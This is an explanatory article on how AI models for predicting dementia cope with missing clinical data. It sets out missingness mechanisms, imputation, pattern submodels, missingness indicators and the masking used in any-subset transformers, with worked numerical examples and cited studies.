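# How Well AI Diagnosis Works When Clinical Data Are Missing

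## Why clinical data are missing and the four ways of responding

Diagnostic AI systems learn from the records of past patients to estimate whether a new patient has a disease or will develop it. Many combine several kinds of clinical data, called modalities, such as brain scans, laboratory tests, genetic results and memory scores. Research studies pay for these tests, so developers can often train a model on people who had all of them. But ordinary clinics order only some of the tests, so the patients who need a diagnosis have gaps in their records.

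Dementia, a decline in memory and thinking severe enough to disrupt daily life, illustrates the problem well because doctors have many ways to investigate it but use only a few on any one patient. Much of the research uses data from one study, the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a public-private project that began in 2003 and follows volunteers with repeated scans, biomarker tests and cognitive tests.

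Suppose a 74-year-old woman at a memory clinic has mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline that falls short of dementia. Staff record her age, sex and years of education, give her cognitive tests and send her for an MRI scan. She has never had an amyloid PET scan, a spinal fluid test or genotyping. Her neurologist has a model that estimates the chance of Alzheimer's dementia within three years, and it is designed to take all six kinds of data as input.

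### What each modality measures

*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (Kamalov, 2026) used these six kinds of data to predict this outcome. Demographics are age, sex and education. Cognition covers four instruments, including the 30-point Mini-Mental State Examination and the Clinical Dementia Rating, in which a clinician grades how much the illness affects daily life. These scores measure the effects of brain disease, whatever its cause.

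Software uses a structural MRI scan to measure the thickness of the cortex and the volume of deeper structures, both of which decrease as Alzheimer's disease destroys tissue. For amyloid PET, a technician injects a radioactive tracer that binds to amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease. The result is a number on the centiloid scale, where 0 is typical of healthy young adults and 100 of people with mild to moderate Alzheimer's dementia. A laboratory measures amyloid-β42 and tau, the protein that forms tangles inside neurons, in cerebrospinal fluid (CSF) collected by lumbar puncture. Genotype means the number of copies, from none to two, of the ε4 variant of the APOE gene. That variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease, but *Standardized Comparison of Clinical, Cognitive, Genetic, Neuroimaging, and Fluid Biomarkers* (Choe, 2026) notes that it gives little information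 about when symptoms will progress.

Some studies add FDG-PET, which maps the brain's use of glucose, but one modality seldom settles a diagnosis. For example, in their review *Multimodal neuroimaging and AI integration in cognitive disorders*, Dang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite work in which 29% of people with dementia with Lewy bodies and 35% of those with frontotemporal dementia had glucose maps that looked like Alzheimer's disease.

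### Why a test is absent

Many memory clinic patients have no biomarker test for Alzheimer's disease. In *Usage and positivity rates of Alzheimer's disease biomarkers in a memory clinic*, Hofmann, Saef and colleagues (2026) found that 1,136 of 10,737 patients (10.6%) at a St. Louis clinic between mid-2021 and March 2025 had any PET, spinal fluid or blood test for the disease. Rates depend heavily on the type of clinic. In the UK study *Eligibility for antiamyloid treatment*, 31% of 500 patients at specialist services had a spinal fluid test and 6.6% had an amyloid PET scan, while two of 517 patients at community memory services had a fluid biomarker test.

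Some clinical data are missing because tests are expensive or hard to get. In *The diagnostic pathway of Alzheimer's disease in real-world clinical practice in Spain* (Sánchez-Juan, Baz and colleagues, 2026), physicians reported MRI for 43.3% of their patients, a spinal fluid test for 12.4% and amyloid PET for 4.8%. Of the 52 specialists surveyed, 78.8% named cost as an obstacle to PET, and the specialists put the average wait for an amyloid scan at 73 days. Employees of Eli Lilly, which sells an amyloid-targeting drug, co-wrote the paper.

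Patients also decline tests. Just over half of the Spanish specialists said patients' reluctance was an obstacle to lumbar puncture. In *Long-term cost-effectiveness of a more accurate diagnostic work-up for dementia*, an Amsterdam memory clinic offered amyloid PET to all 1,076 of its patients and 600 did not take it up, though the scan was part of a research project and some may not have wanted to join one. Other patients cannot safely have a test. In the Swedish study *Eligibility for amyloid targeting therapies among primary care patients with cognitive symptoms*, doctors avoided lumbar puncture in some patients on anticoagulants and ordered PET instead, so these patients lacked one kind of data but had another.

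Data can also be missing because of a clinician's judgement. The criteria for amyloid PET in *Semiquantitative Approach to Amyloid Positron Emission Tomography Interpretation in Clinical Practice* required that the cause of impairment remain uncertain after a specialist's evaluation and that the result be likely to change diagnosis and management. Under such criteria, a patient whose diagnosis looks obvious gets no scan, so the missing result reflects what the doctor already thought.

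Research cohorts also have missing data, in a pattern that follows the study protocol. ADNI's first phase excluded anyone who refused MRI, but aimed to scan only half of its participants with PET and to collect cerebrospinal fluid (CSF) from at least a fifth. Of the 763 ADNI participants Kamalov later selected, 382 lacked PET, 232 lacked CSF, 20 lacked MRI and one lacked a genotype. Nearly all of them had been genotyped, whereas clinics do not routinely genotype, and the woman, like most patients, has no genotype on record.

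### Three mechanisms of missingness

Statisticians classify missing data by what the absence depends on. In the definitions below, X stands for all the facts about a patient, recorded or not, X_obs for the recorded facts, and M for the set of missing modalities. Data are missing completely at random if P(M | X) = P(M), meaning that nothing about the patient affects the chance of a gap. They are missing at random if P(M | X) = P(M | X_obs), meaning that the chance can vary only with recorded facts. They are missing not at random if the chance still depends on unrecorded facts, such as the missing value itself, after accounting for the recorded ones.

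In ADNI's first phase, PET data were close to missing completely at random because the investigators randomly assigned participants to the PET arm, though people could decline. *Predicting missing biomarker data in a longitudinal study of Alzheimer disease* (Lo and Jagust, 2012) found that PET participation at enrolment was consistent with chance among cognitively normal participants. Among those with mild cognitive impairment, however, people who did better on a cognitive scale were more likely to be in the PET group.

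The St. Louis clinic's data are plausibly missing at random. Clinicians chose which biomarker test to order, and their choices varied with patients' age and severity. Median age was 71.8 years for patients who had only a spinal fluid test and 75.4 for those who had only a blood test, and 12% of the PET group had dementia, compared with 26% of the blood-test group. If age and severity, which are both recorded, fully explained the choice of test, the results of the tests a patient did not get would be missing at random.

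When advanced dementia keeps patients from being scanned, their scans are missing not at random, meaning that whether a scan is missing depends on what it would have shown. The Stockholm study *Blood Biomarkers of Alzheimer's Disease and Patterns of Structural Brain Changes* scanned 555 people without dementia or disability from a cohort of 3,363. Scans of the excluded people would probably have shown more brain shrinkage. But the same scans would be missing at random if the record included a full measure of severity and severity alone decided who was scanned.

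Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Debiasing Medical Multimodal Representation Learning with Missing Modalities*, describe ADNI in these terms, saying that enrolment restrictions keep people with advanced dementia from being scanned. Lo and Jagust found a less consistent pattern. Poor cognition predicted missing follow-up MRI among normal participants and those with mild impairment, but in the Alzheimer's group, people with higher dementia ratings were more likely to stay, perhaps because relatives made the decision for them. That group had only mild disease at entry, so we can't infer from it what happens in advanced dementia.

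Analysts cannot tell from the recorded data alone whether values are missing at random or missing not at random, because the answer depends on the missing values themselves. Lo and Jagust therefore recommend sensitivity analyses, which repeat a calculation under different assumptions. Gorbach (2025), in *Pattern Mixture Sensitivity Analyses via Multiple Imputations*, gives an example of a wrong assumption in a dementia model built on repeated memory tests. If people skip tests because their memory is failing, and the analyst assumes otherwise, the model may overestimate memory in the population and give misleading estimates of risk.

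One patient's data can be missing through several mechanisms at once. Suppose the woman's clinic genotypes nobody. Within that clinic, her genotype is missing completely at random. If she had no spinal tap because she takes an anticoagulant, which her record lists, her spinal fluid result is missing at random. If her neurologist skipped PET on a hunch that isn't in the notes, her PET scan is missing not at random.

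### Patterns, and single missing values

A missingness pattern is the set of modalities that a patient lacks. Kamalov treats demographics and cognition as always present, since any clinical encounter can supply them, and lets MRI, PET, CSF and genotype be absent. Each of these four can be present or absent, which gives 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Excluding the one with nothing missing leaves 15 patterns: four with one modality missing, six with two, four with three and one with all four. The woman lacks PET, CSF and genotype.

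Real patients are not spread evenly over the 15 patterns. Of the 456 people with gaps in Kamalov's ADNI selection, 436 had one of three patterns: 211 lacked only PET, 166 lacked PET and CSF, and 59 lacked only CSF. Only one participant lacked a genotype, so at most one can have shared the woman's pattern. Hospital records are more varied. Zhu and colleagues looked at six kinds of data in MIMIC-IV, a large hospital database, and found 47 of the 64 possible combinations among patients in a mortality task and 54 in a readmission task.

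Missing a whole modality is different from missing a single value within one. If the woman tires and leaves a word-list test unfinished, her other cognitive scores still give a fair idea of how she would have done. In ADNI's first phase, 198 participants with mild cognitive impairment had a baseline CSF amyloid value and 195 had a tau value, so a few samples gave one result without the other. When nobody takes a spinal fluid sample, amyloid, tau and their ratios are all missing, and any estimate has to come from other modalities. *Imputation-Based Variable Selection Method for Block-Wise Missing Data* calls this block-wise missingness.

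### Four responses

Developers can respond to missing data in four ways, which act at different stages: training, when the model learns from past patients; testing, when researchers score it on other patients with known outcomes; and use, when clinicians apply it to someone like the woman at the clinic.

Complete-case exclusion drops from training and testing every record that lacks a required modality. In clinical use, a patient with missing tests gets no estimate until she has had them. Lo and Jagust observed in 2012 that most longitudinal Alzheimer's studies excluded incomplete records, on the assumption that complete records are a random sample of all records. Complete-case exclusion would shrink Kamalov's selection from 763 people to 307, and the 456 excluded may differ from those who remain.

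Imputation replaces missing data with estimates and can be used at all three stages. The simplest version gives the woman the average amyloid, tau and genotype values of the training patients. Multiple imputation uses what is known about her. Kamalov's version draws twenty plausible sets of values conditional on the observed modalities, runs the model on each and averages the predictions. Other methods generate a whole scan. Dang and colleagues, for example, describe networks that synthesise FDG-PET images from MRI. Zhu and colleagues object that this is ill-posed, since many different scans are compatible with the same observed data. Developers can also add a missingness indicator, an extra input that marks a value as absent. With any of these methods, developers must derive the rule for filling in values from the training patients alone and then keep it fixed. Choe, for instance, computed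 medians on each training group and applied them unchanged to the patients held back for testing.

A third option is to train a separate model for each set of available modalities in advance, then have the software pick the one that matches the patient. Kamalov's six modalities would need 16 models, and the woman would get the one for demographics, cognition and MRI. That model could learn from all 743 people in the selection who had an MRI, ignoring any further tests they had. Training it only on people with exactly her set of modalities would match her better but leave at most one person to learn from. Late fusion, a related method, needs fewer models because it trains one per modality and combines their outputs by averaging or voting. Dang and colleagues say it can handle absent modalities without retraining but does not model how the modalities relate to one another.

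An any-subset model is a single model that accepts whatever modalities a patient has. It trains on incomplete records, then runs unchanged in testing and use. Many are transformers, neural networks that take in a list of items and weigh each against the others. Attention masking stops the network from reading absent items, and modality dropout hides some modalities at random during training so that the model learns to work without them. For the woman, the list would hold three items instead of six, with no invented PET result. Some of these models overlap with imputation because they put a learned stand-in where the absent item would be.

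### How researchers score the models

Four measures recur in this research, and Kamalov's 307 complete records can illustrate them. Of the 307 people, 91 developed Alzheimer's dementia within 36 months and 216 did not.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the model ranks people. Pairing each of the 91 with each of the 216 makes 19,656 pairs, and AUROC is the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the person who developed dementia, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

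The precision-recall area summarises a model's precision across all levels of recall. Precision is the share of people flagged as likely cases who do develop the disease, and recall is the share of all people who develop the disease that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for a flag raises recall but usually lowers precision. Random guessing gives an area about equal to the disease's frequency, here 0.30, so a value means little without the frequency.

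The Brier score is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of dementia and y is 1 if the person developed it and 0 if not. Lower scores are better. A prediction of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the person develops dementia and 0.64 if not. Giving all 307 people the same probability of 0.30 would produce a score of about 0.21.

Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If 100 people each get a prediction of 30%, about 30 of them should develop the disease. Researchers often report a calibration slope, which is ideally 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated. Ranking measures such as AUROC and precision-recall area don't detect these errors. If a model halved every probability, both measures would stay the same, but a patient with a true risk of 60% would get a prediction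 of 30%. A model can also be well calibrated over a whole cohort but badly calibrated among the people who lack a PET scan.

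## What statistical theory says about predicting from incomplete data

### Two risks for one patient

The best prediction for a patient with gaps in her record is the share of similar patients who have or develop the disease, but it is hard to decide who counts as similar. For the woman at the memory clinic, similar patients could be everyone with her age, cognitive scores and MRI results, or only those who also lack PET, spinal fluid results and a genotype.

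Let Y be 1 if a patient has or develops the disease and 0 if not. The pattern-aware risk is P(Y = 1 | X_obs, M), where X_obs is the recorded values and M is the set of missing modalities. No other prediction from the same record has a better expected Brier score. Josse, Prost and Varoquaux (2019), in *On the consistency of supervised learning with missing values*, write this ideal predictor as a collection of functions, one for each missingness pattern, so d inputs that can be absent need up to 2^d functions.

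Catoire, Genuer and Proust-Lima (2026), in *Prediction with Missing Data*, distinguish the pattern-aware risk, which uses the pattern of missing values, from the pattern-blind risk, P(Y = 1 | X_obs), which ignores it. In their example, doctors want to predict whether an accident victim has a severe brain injury, partly from whether she takes anticoagulants. A patient with a brain injury may be unable to answer, so injury is more likely when the medication field is empty. Only the pattern-aware risk takes this into account.

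An invented example shows the difference. A hospital has 1,000 patients, 400 of whom have a disease. A biomarker test would be positive in 90% of the patients with the disease and 20% of those without it. The test is missing for 50% of the patients with the disease, perhaps because the sickest can't tolerate it, and for 20% of the others. Within each group, whether the test is missing doesn't depend on what the result would have been. So 200 patients with the disease and 120 without it have no result, and the pattern-aware risk for an untested patient is 200/320, or 0.625. If the patient's record contains no other information, the pattern-blind risk is the rate among all 1,000 patients, 0.40. Among tested patients, the risk is 180/276, or 0.652, after a positive result and 20/404, or 0.050, after a negative one.

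### Why prediction differs from estimating an effect

Most of the theory of missing data concerns estimation, such as measuring how strongly amyloid raises the risk of dementia. Replacing missing values with the average is a well-known mistake in estimation because it pulls the measured association towards zero. If values are missing not at random, standard methods give biased estimates, and correcting them requires a model of why the values are missing, which nobody can check against the data.

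A biased estimate does less harm in prediction, where the aim is accurate probabilities for new patients, whose data will also have gaps. Sperrin and colleagues made this case in 2020. According to Kamalov's summary, they argue that developers should want a model that performs well on the incomplete data it will receive. This favours training on data with the same gaps and, in some settings, adding indicators that mark which values are missing.

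Catoire and colleagues explain why prediction can succeed even when estimation fails. Each record shows which values are missing, so an analyst can estimate the pattern-aware risk directly, whatever caused the gaps. In the invented hospital, that means counting how many of the 320 untested patients have the disease. The pattern-blind risk can be harder to find. To get the risk for everyone whose biomarker is positive, tested or not, the analyst needs to know how many untested patients would have tested positive, which requires an assumption about the mechanism, such as missing at random.

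Multiple imputation for estimation uses each person's outcome to help fill in the missing predictors. A doctor using a diagnostic model doesn't yet know the outcome, which is the diagnosis, so she can't fill in a new patient's record the same way. In *Compatibility of Missing Data Handling Methods*, Tsvetanova, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) tested combinations of methods on simulated data and lung surgery records. Many common combinations gave biased estimates of how well the model would perform. They recommend using the same imputation method in development and validation if the finished model will accept missing values, and multiple imputation at both stages if it will require complete records.

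### Filling in a constant

The simplest imputation rule can be enough. Josse and colleagues analyse a procedure with three steps:

1. Replace every missing value of an input in the training data with the same constant, such as the average.
2. Train a learner flexible enough to approximate any relationship, such as a suitable decision tree or nearest-neighbour method.
3. Fill in the same constant for new patients.

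They prove that this procedure is consistent, meaning that its predictions approach the best possible ones as the training set grows without limit. It works because the constant marks the patients whose result is missing. In the invented hospital, 40.6% of the tested patients are positive, so filling in the average gives every untested patient the value 0.406. A flexible learner can then fit the patients at 0, 0.406 and 1 separately, giving the correct pattern-aware risks of 0.050, 0.625 and 0.652.

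The basic theorem applies when one continuous input can be missing, the gap depends only on inputs that are always present, and the random part of the outcome is independent of the gap. The proof extends to several missing inputs under similar conditions. For inputs with a few discrete values, Josse and colleagues suggest adding a "missing" category. In the invented hospital, the gaps depend on the disease, so the conditions fail, but simple counting shows that the result still holds.

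The procedure fails if developers fill in the constant only when they use the model. Suppose they train on the 680 complete cases and give untested patients the average biomarker value. Interpolating linearly between the model's two risks gives 0.050 + 0.406 × (0.652 − 0.050) = 0.294. This equals the disease rate among tested patients, 200/680, and is less than half the true rate of 0.625 among untested patients.

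This failure can happen even when data are missing completely at random. Josse and colleagues give an example in which an input X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the outcome is X² plus noise, and half the X values are missing by chance. When X is missing, the best prediction of the outcome is the average of X², which is 1/3. Putting the average X into the correct formula instead gives (1/2)² = 1/4.

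The result also fails when the learner is inflexible. A straight-line regression trained on all 1,000 mean-filled records would predict a risk of 0.155 for patients with a negative test, three times their true risk, and 0.40 for untested patients. Adding a missingness indicator fixes this case by giving the regression a separate term for untested patients. With more inputs, the regression may also need terms that let the effect of one input change when another is missing.

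Decision trees can handle missing values without filling them in with a constant. At each split, the version that Josse and colleagues recommend tries sending patients with a missing value to the left, sending them to the right, and giving them their own branch. It keeps whichever option reduces the error most.

### What counts as a good imputation

In *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021), Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues extend the result to almost any smooth rule for filling in values, any number of missing inputs and any missingness mechanism, including missing not at random. The result still requires a sufficiently flexible learner, and it assumes that the random part of the outcome averages zero given the recorded values and which values are missing.

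Their proof is geometric. Three blood values can be plotted as a point in three-dimensional space, and complete records can lie anywhere in that space. If one value is missing and a rule computes it from the other two, the record must lie on a surface. With two missing, it lies on a curve, and with all three missing, every record lies at the same point. For almost any rule, the surfaces for different patterns of missing values overlap so little that a record's position shows which values were missing. A flexible learner can therefore fit the right function on each surface, even if the filled-in values are poor guesses.

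Accurate imputation is thus unnecessary with unlimited data, and it may not be sufficient either. Le Morvan and colleagues consider a developer who knows the true risk function for complete records and fills each gap with the best single guess, the average value among people with the same recorded data and the same pattern of missing data. The developer's prediction can still be wrong. For one missing input, the error is roughly half the curvature of the risk function times the variance of the missing value around the guess. In the X² example, the curvature is 2 and the variance of X is 1/12, so the error is 1/12, the difference between 1/3 and 1/4. There is no error if the risk function is a straight line or the recorded data determine the missing value.

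The rule for filling in missing values affects how hard it is to learn to predict from the filled-in data. If the true relationship is linear and developers fill in constants, the best prediction function has up to 2^d linear pieces, where d is the number of input variables. If the relationship is curved and they fill in best guesses, the best function generally has sudden jumps. Le Morvan and colleagues therefore suggest training the imputation and the predictor together, using a neural network called NeuMiss. In their simulations, this did better than imputing first and then training the predictor.

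These theorems describe very large training sets, but clinical studies are small. *R-miss-tastic* (2019), a guide to software for missing data, notes that multiple imputation can outperform mean imputation when data are limited, even though mean imputation is recommended for very large samples. Better guesses may also improve predictions only slightly, as *Imputation for prediction: beware of diminishing returns* (2024) warns. The paper adds that most imputation methods are invalid for values missing not at random, which researchers generally assume is the case for naturally occurring gaps.

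### Why a generated scan adds no information about the patient

Suppose software generates an amyloid PET scan for the woman from her MRI, age and cognitive scores. The software has no access to her brain except through those data. Call the generated scan G, and let the software use random noise that is unrelated to her health. Then

P(Y = 1 | X_obs, G) = P(Y = 1 | X_obs).

Once her recorded data are known, the generated scan can't change her true risk. The same holds if we also condition on M.

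Suppose her recorded data imply a 60% chance that a real scan would be positive. Suppose also that dementia risk depends only on amyloid, and is 50% with a positive scan and 10% with a negative one. Her risk is then 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%. If the software generates one positive scan and the model treats it as real, the model overestimates her risk at 50%. If the software generates many scans, about 60% of them positive, and the model averages its predictions, the result is about 34%, which a model could have computed from her recorded data alone.

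A generated scan can still help a model to learn. The software that generates it learns how MRI relates to PET from other patients, whose outcomes need not be known, so it may train on more people than the diagnostic model can. Kamalov similarly notes that substitutes in general may carry population information that improves the prediction. A good guess can also simplify the function the diagnostic model has to learn. With a linear outcome, for example, the best prediction is a linear function of the best-guess values. A model can learn that function from far fewer patients than it would need to learn the 2^d pieces that constant filling requires. How much this helps on real scans has to be tested by experiment.

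### One model for each pattern

Developers can also avoid filling in anything. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume (2018), in *Missing data and prediction*, propose pattern submodels, which are separate models that each train only on patients with one exact missingness pattern. The argument for them is short. The expected error of the whole system is the sum, over patterns, of the pattern's frequency times the expected error within it:

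expected error = Σ_m P(M = m) × expected error among patients with pattern m.

Each term depends on one submodel, so making each submodel as accurate as possible minimises the total. The argument needs no assumption about why data are missing. It applies to error measures calculated one patient at a time, such as the Brier score, but not directly to AUROC, which compares patients with different patterns of missing data.

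Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume tested pattern submodels in simulations and on SUPPORT, a hospital study of 9,105 patients. The submodels generally outperformed constant filling, complete-case models and multiple imputation, although multiple imputation could match them when data were missing at random.

The drawback is that each submodel gets little data. Twenty optional laboratory values, for example, can produce more than a million patterns of missing data. The review *Informative presence and observation in routine health data* says the number of candidate submodels becomes intractable as the number of predictors grows. Even the 16 patterns in Kamalov's ADNI selection are too many, since 12 of them include only 20 people in total.

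Submodels can also train on data from people who had further tests. Fletcher Mercaldo and Blume call these complete-case submodels and warn that their validity depends on data being missing completely at random. In the invented hospital, a complete-case submodel for untested patients would train on all 1,000 people, ignoring the test results, and predict a probability of 0.40. A pattern submodel would train on only the 320 untested people and predict 0.625.

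Catoire and colleagues compared methods on 678 accident patients at a Bordeaux hospital, 147 of whom had severe injuries. Three of the four predictors could be missing, and all eight possible patterns of missing data occurred. Pattern submodels had the best Brier score overall (0.165, against 0.228 for multiple imputation; lower is better), mostly because they did well on the 424 complete records. The four rarest patterns had 38 patients in all, and the submodels did worse than multiple imputation on each of them. For the 15 patients who lacked both an oxygen reading and information about clotting disorders, the submodels scored 0.343 and multiple imputation scored 0.236.

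However, the overall comparison is weak evidence for submodels. Giving every patient the average risk of 21.7% would score about 0.170, only slightly worse than the submodels and better than multiple imputation. Adding missingness indicators to multiple imputation worsened the score to 0.299, although in theory this method should match the submodels. Catoire and colleagues suggest that this happened because the regression lacked terms for interactions between the predictors and the indicators.

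### The dispute over indicators

An indicator model for the invented hospital correctly gives untested patients a risk of 0.625. Suppose a second clinic has the same mix of patients and the same test, but misses tests at random because its machine often breaks down. Untested patients there have a risk of 0.40, but the indicator model still gives 0.625, and the complete-case model with the mean filled in gives 0.294.

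| | Positive test | Negative test | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| True risk, first hospital | 0.652 | 0.050 | 0.625 |
| True risk, second clinic | 0.750 | 0.077 | 0.400 |
| Complete-case model, mean filled in | 0.652 | 0.050 | 0.294 |
| Indicator model | 0.652 | 0.050 | 0.625 |
| Multiple imputation using diagnoses in training | 0.750 | 0.077 | 0.400 |

The last row comes from imputing the first hospital's missing results separately for diseased and disease-free patients. Imputation gives a positive result to 90% (180) of the 200 untested diseased patients and 20% (24) of the 120 untested disease-free patients. The completed data contain 480 positives, of whom 360 are diseased, so the risk after a positive result is 0.75. This recovers the pattern-blind risks only because, among people with the same disease status, whether a result is missing is unrelated to what it would have been. In simulations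 by Catoire and colleagues, multiple imputation came close to the best pattern-blind predictions when that condition held, but matched neither target in two scenarios where it did not.

Supporters of indicators point out that a missing test is itself informative. In the Bordeaux data, the oxygen reading was missing for 48 of the 147 severely injured patients (33%) and 73 of the other 531 (14%). Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, include the pattern of missing data in their model for this reason, noting that hospital patients with all four kinds of data had a higher readmission rate than the rest. In *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), indicators generally outperformed imputation at predicting bloodstream infections. *Comparison of missing data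 handling methods for variant pathogenicity predictors* cites work showing that incomplete data can allow better predictions than complete data when missingness is related to the outcome.

Critics object that this signal comes from the testing habits of a particular place and time. Zhu and colleagues treat the link between patterns and outcomes as a bias and remove it by adjusting for the pattern. Despite its results, the bloodstream infection study warns that a change in clinical practice or policy can alter what a missing value means. Josse and colleagues note that research can cause such a change. If a study shows that a variable is important, clinicians may start measuring it routinely, and the few patients still without a measurement will differ from those who lacked one before.

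In the example, the indicator model is off by 0.225 for an untested patient at the second clinic, and a pattern-blind model is off by the same amount at the first hospital. Either error adds 0.225², or about 0.05, to the expected Brier score for that patient. The choice between the models therefore depends on how likely testing habits are to change, and Catoire and colleagues advise developers to choose their target before building the model.

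### When testing habits change

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (2022) defines missingness shift as a difference in the missing-data mechanism between where a model is trained and where doctors use it. The problem is hardest when records store missing values as zeros. A "no" in a patient's history can then mean either that she doesn't have a condition or that nobody asked, so developers can't build an indicator for missing values, and the usual imputation methods don't apply.

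Leaving out the indicator does not protect a model from the shift. In the invented hospital, the complete-case model has no indicator, but it predicts a risk of 0.652 after a positive test, while the true risk at the second clinic is 0.75. The model was trained only on tested patients, and the first hospital's testing habits left too few diseased people in that group.

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift*, found evidence of this in intensive care records. They trained models to predict later deaths from laboratory results in the first 24 hours, using patients admitted on weekdays. They then tested the models on weekend admissions, when staff order tests differently. The researchers' network also learned to predict which of 21 tests staff would order and when the next test would come. It performed better than models that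 ignored the ordering process, and its performance dropped less on weekend admissions. Weekends in the same unit are a fairly mild shift, though, and a new hospital might differ much more.

Models trained to rely less on missing values are also vulnerable to changes in which values are missing. *Prediction Models That Learn to Avoid Missing Values* (2025) describes decision trees that use a variable mainly where earlier splits imply that staff recorded it. If a clinic changes its rules for ordering tests, the tree may require a value that is no longer recorded.

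Other researchers design models for shifts they can't foresee. *Prediction with Incomplete Data under Agnostic Mask Distribution Shift* (2023) presents a method called StableMiss and tests it on simulated data. When values were missing completely at random in training but whether they were missing depended on recorded data in testing, StableMiss cut the gap between NeuMiss's error and the best achievable error by 39%. With the two mechanisms swapped, it cut the gap by 24%. Both mechanisms count as missing at random, so neither test covers a shift like the one in the example, where a missing value is informative about the disease in one place and not in another.

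Results from real hospitals are more modest. *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) uses intensive care records from 76 hospitals to compare prediction sets that account for missingness with sets that don't. A prediction set is a list of possible outcomes built to include the true one at a chosen rate. Averaged within hospitals, the adjustment for missingness improved the study's measure by 0.0045 for logistic regression and 0.0004 for a neural network, and worsened it by 0.0023 for boosted trees. None of the three differences was distinguishable from zero after correction for multiple comparisons.

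## How one model can accept any subset of tests

Training a separate model for each combination of missing tests splits patients into smaller groups. A single model that accepts any subset of tests learns from all patients at once, so what it learns about MRI from people who also had PET can improve its prediction for the woman at the memory clinic, who had no PET scan. To build one, developers need a network that still runs when inputs are missing and a training procedure that covers many combinations of tests.

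### The Boston University transformer

Xue, Kowshik and colleagues (2024), in *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data*, built a transformer at Boston University that gives each patient thirteen probabilities. Three are for normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment and dementia, and ten are for causes of dementia, such as Alzheimer's disease, stroke and Lewy body disease. They used data from 51,269 people in nine cohorts, including people with incomplete records.

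Besides MRI scans, the model accepts up to 391 features, including age, medical history, medications and individual test scores. The software first converts each feature into a vector, a list of 256 numbers, so that the transformer can treat different kinds of data alike. It multiplies a number such as age by learned weights, and looks up a category such as sex in a table of learned vectors. For an MRI scan, an image network reduces a cube of about two million points to 49,152 numbers, and a smaller network reduces those to 256.

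The transformer then combines the vectors in layers. Each layer updates every vector with a weighted average of all of them, using weights computed from the patient's own data. An attention mask sets the weight of any missing feature to exactly zero. Suppose the network gives relevance scores of 2 to the woman's Mini-Mental result, 1 to her MRI scan and 3 to her APOE genotype. Without the mask, the weights would be proportional to e², e¹ and e³, or 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. Because her genotype is missing, the mask replaces its score with minus infinity. The genotype's weight becomes zero, the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and any placeholder stored for the genotype cannot affect the result.

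A final layer takes the transformer's output, and thirteen separate classifiers each give a probability. The probabilities don't have to add up to one, because a person can have both Alzheimer's disease and vascular disease.

### Random feature masking

A mask lets the network run on an incomplete record, but its predictions may be poor if it rarely met such records in training. Xue and colleagues therefore hide extra features during training, using this rule:

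1. Put the patient's set of features, S, in a random order.
2. Draw a whole number i at random from 1 to the number of features in S.
3. Keep the first i features and mask all those after position i.

Suppose a patient has four features and the random order is memory score, genotype, age, MRI. If i is 2, the network predicts from only the first two features, the memory score and genotype. The researchers draw a new order and a new i throughout training, so each patient's data yields many different incomplete records.

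With 391 features there are more than 10¹¹⁷ subsets, too many to train on individually. The rule samples them so that all subset sizes are equally likely, as are all subsets of the same size. In the four-feature example, each single feature has a probability of 1/16, each of the six pairs 1/24, each set of three 1/16, and the full set 1/4.

If a coin flip decided whether to hide each of a patient's 391 features, training would nearly always keep between 166 and 225 of them, so a family doctor's record with 20 features would almost never occur. Under Xue and colleagues' rule, keeping 20 features is as likely as keeping 200. The rule also hides related features together more often. It has about a 4.5% chance of masking a particular group of 20 test scores all at once, compared with about one in a million for coin flips.

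The idea comes from Shapley values, a method of dividing the credit for a prediction among features. The method adds features one at a time in random order and averages how much each addition changes the prediction. The sets of features formed this way, apart from the empty set, are the ones the masking rule keeps.

Diagnoses can be missing too. Xue and colleagues merged cohorts that studied different diseases, so a person from a study of frontotemporal dementia might have no label for vascular disease. The researchers calculate the error separately for each of the thirteen outputs and leave out the errors for missing labels, because treating a missing label as a "no" would train the model on false negatives. A person with five known labels therefore helps to train the shared transformer and five classifiers, but not the other eight.

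The error formula gives extra weight to rare diagnoses and to cases the model gets badly wrong. It also adds a small penalty unless the model scores each condition the patient has at least 0.25 above each one they don't have. The extra weight raises the predicted probabilities of rare conditions, so the outputs are more useful for ranking patients than for estimating their risk.

### What a model learns from random masking

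Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Knockout*, work out what a network learns when developers hide inputs at random and put a fixed placeholder value in their place. Their result needs two conditions. The placeholder must be a value that never occurs in real data, and the choice of what to hide must not depend on the patient. The best prediction for a record with placeholders is then the pattern-blind risk, P(Y = 1 | X_obs). The training error is a weighted sum:

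training error = Σ_m P(hide m) × expected error when m is hidden.

This looks like the sum for pattern submodels, but one network has to keep every term low, and the developers choose each term's weight. If they know that clinics often lack both PET and spinal fluid results, they can hide the two together more often.

This result assumes complete training records, and natural gaps complicate it. Suppose developers at the invented hospital hide half of its 680 biomarker results at random and use one placeholder for both the hidden results and the tests that were never done. The placeholder then stands for 340 tested patients, 100 of whom have the disease, and 320 untested patients, 200 of whom have it. For a patient with no result, the model learns a risk of 300/660, or 0.455. This falls between the pattern-blind risk of 0.400 and the pattern-aware risk of 0.625, and it would change with the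 share of results hidden.

Nguyen and colleagues solve this with a second placeholder for natural gaps that aren't random. They also apply the random hiding to everyone, including patients who had no test. In the invented hospital, the first placeholder then stands for a random half of all 1,000 patients, and the model learns a risk of 0.400 for it and 0.625 for the second. The user picks the placeholder that fits the reason for the gap. At the second clinic, where the machine breaks down at random, the model gives the correct risk for an untested patient with the first placeholder, but its risk estimate after a positive result is still wrong.

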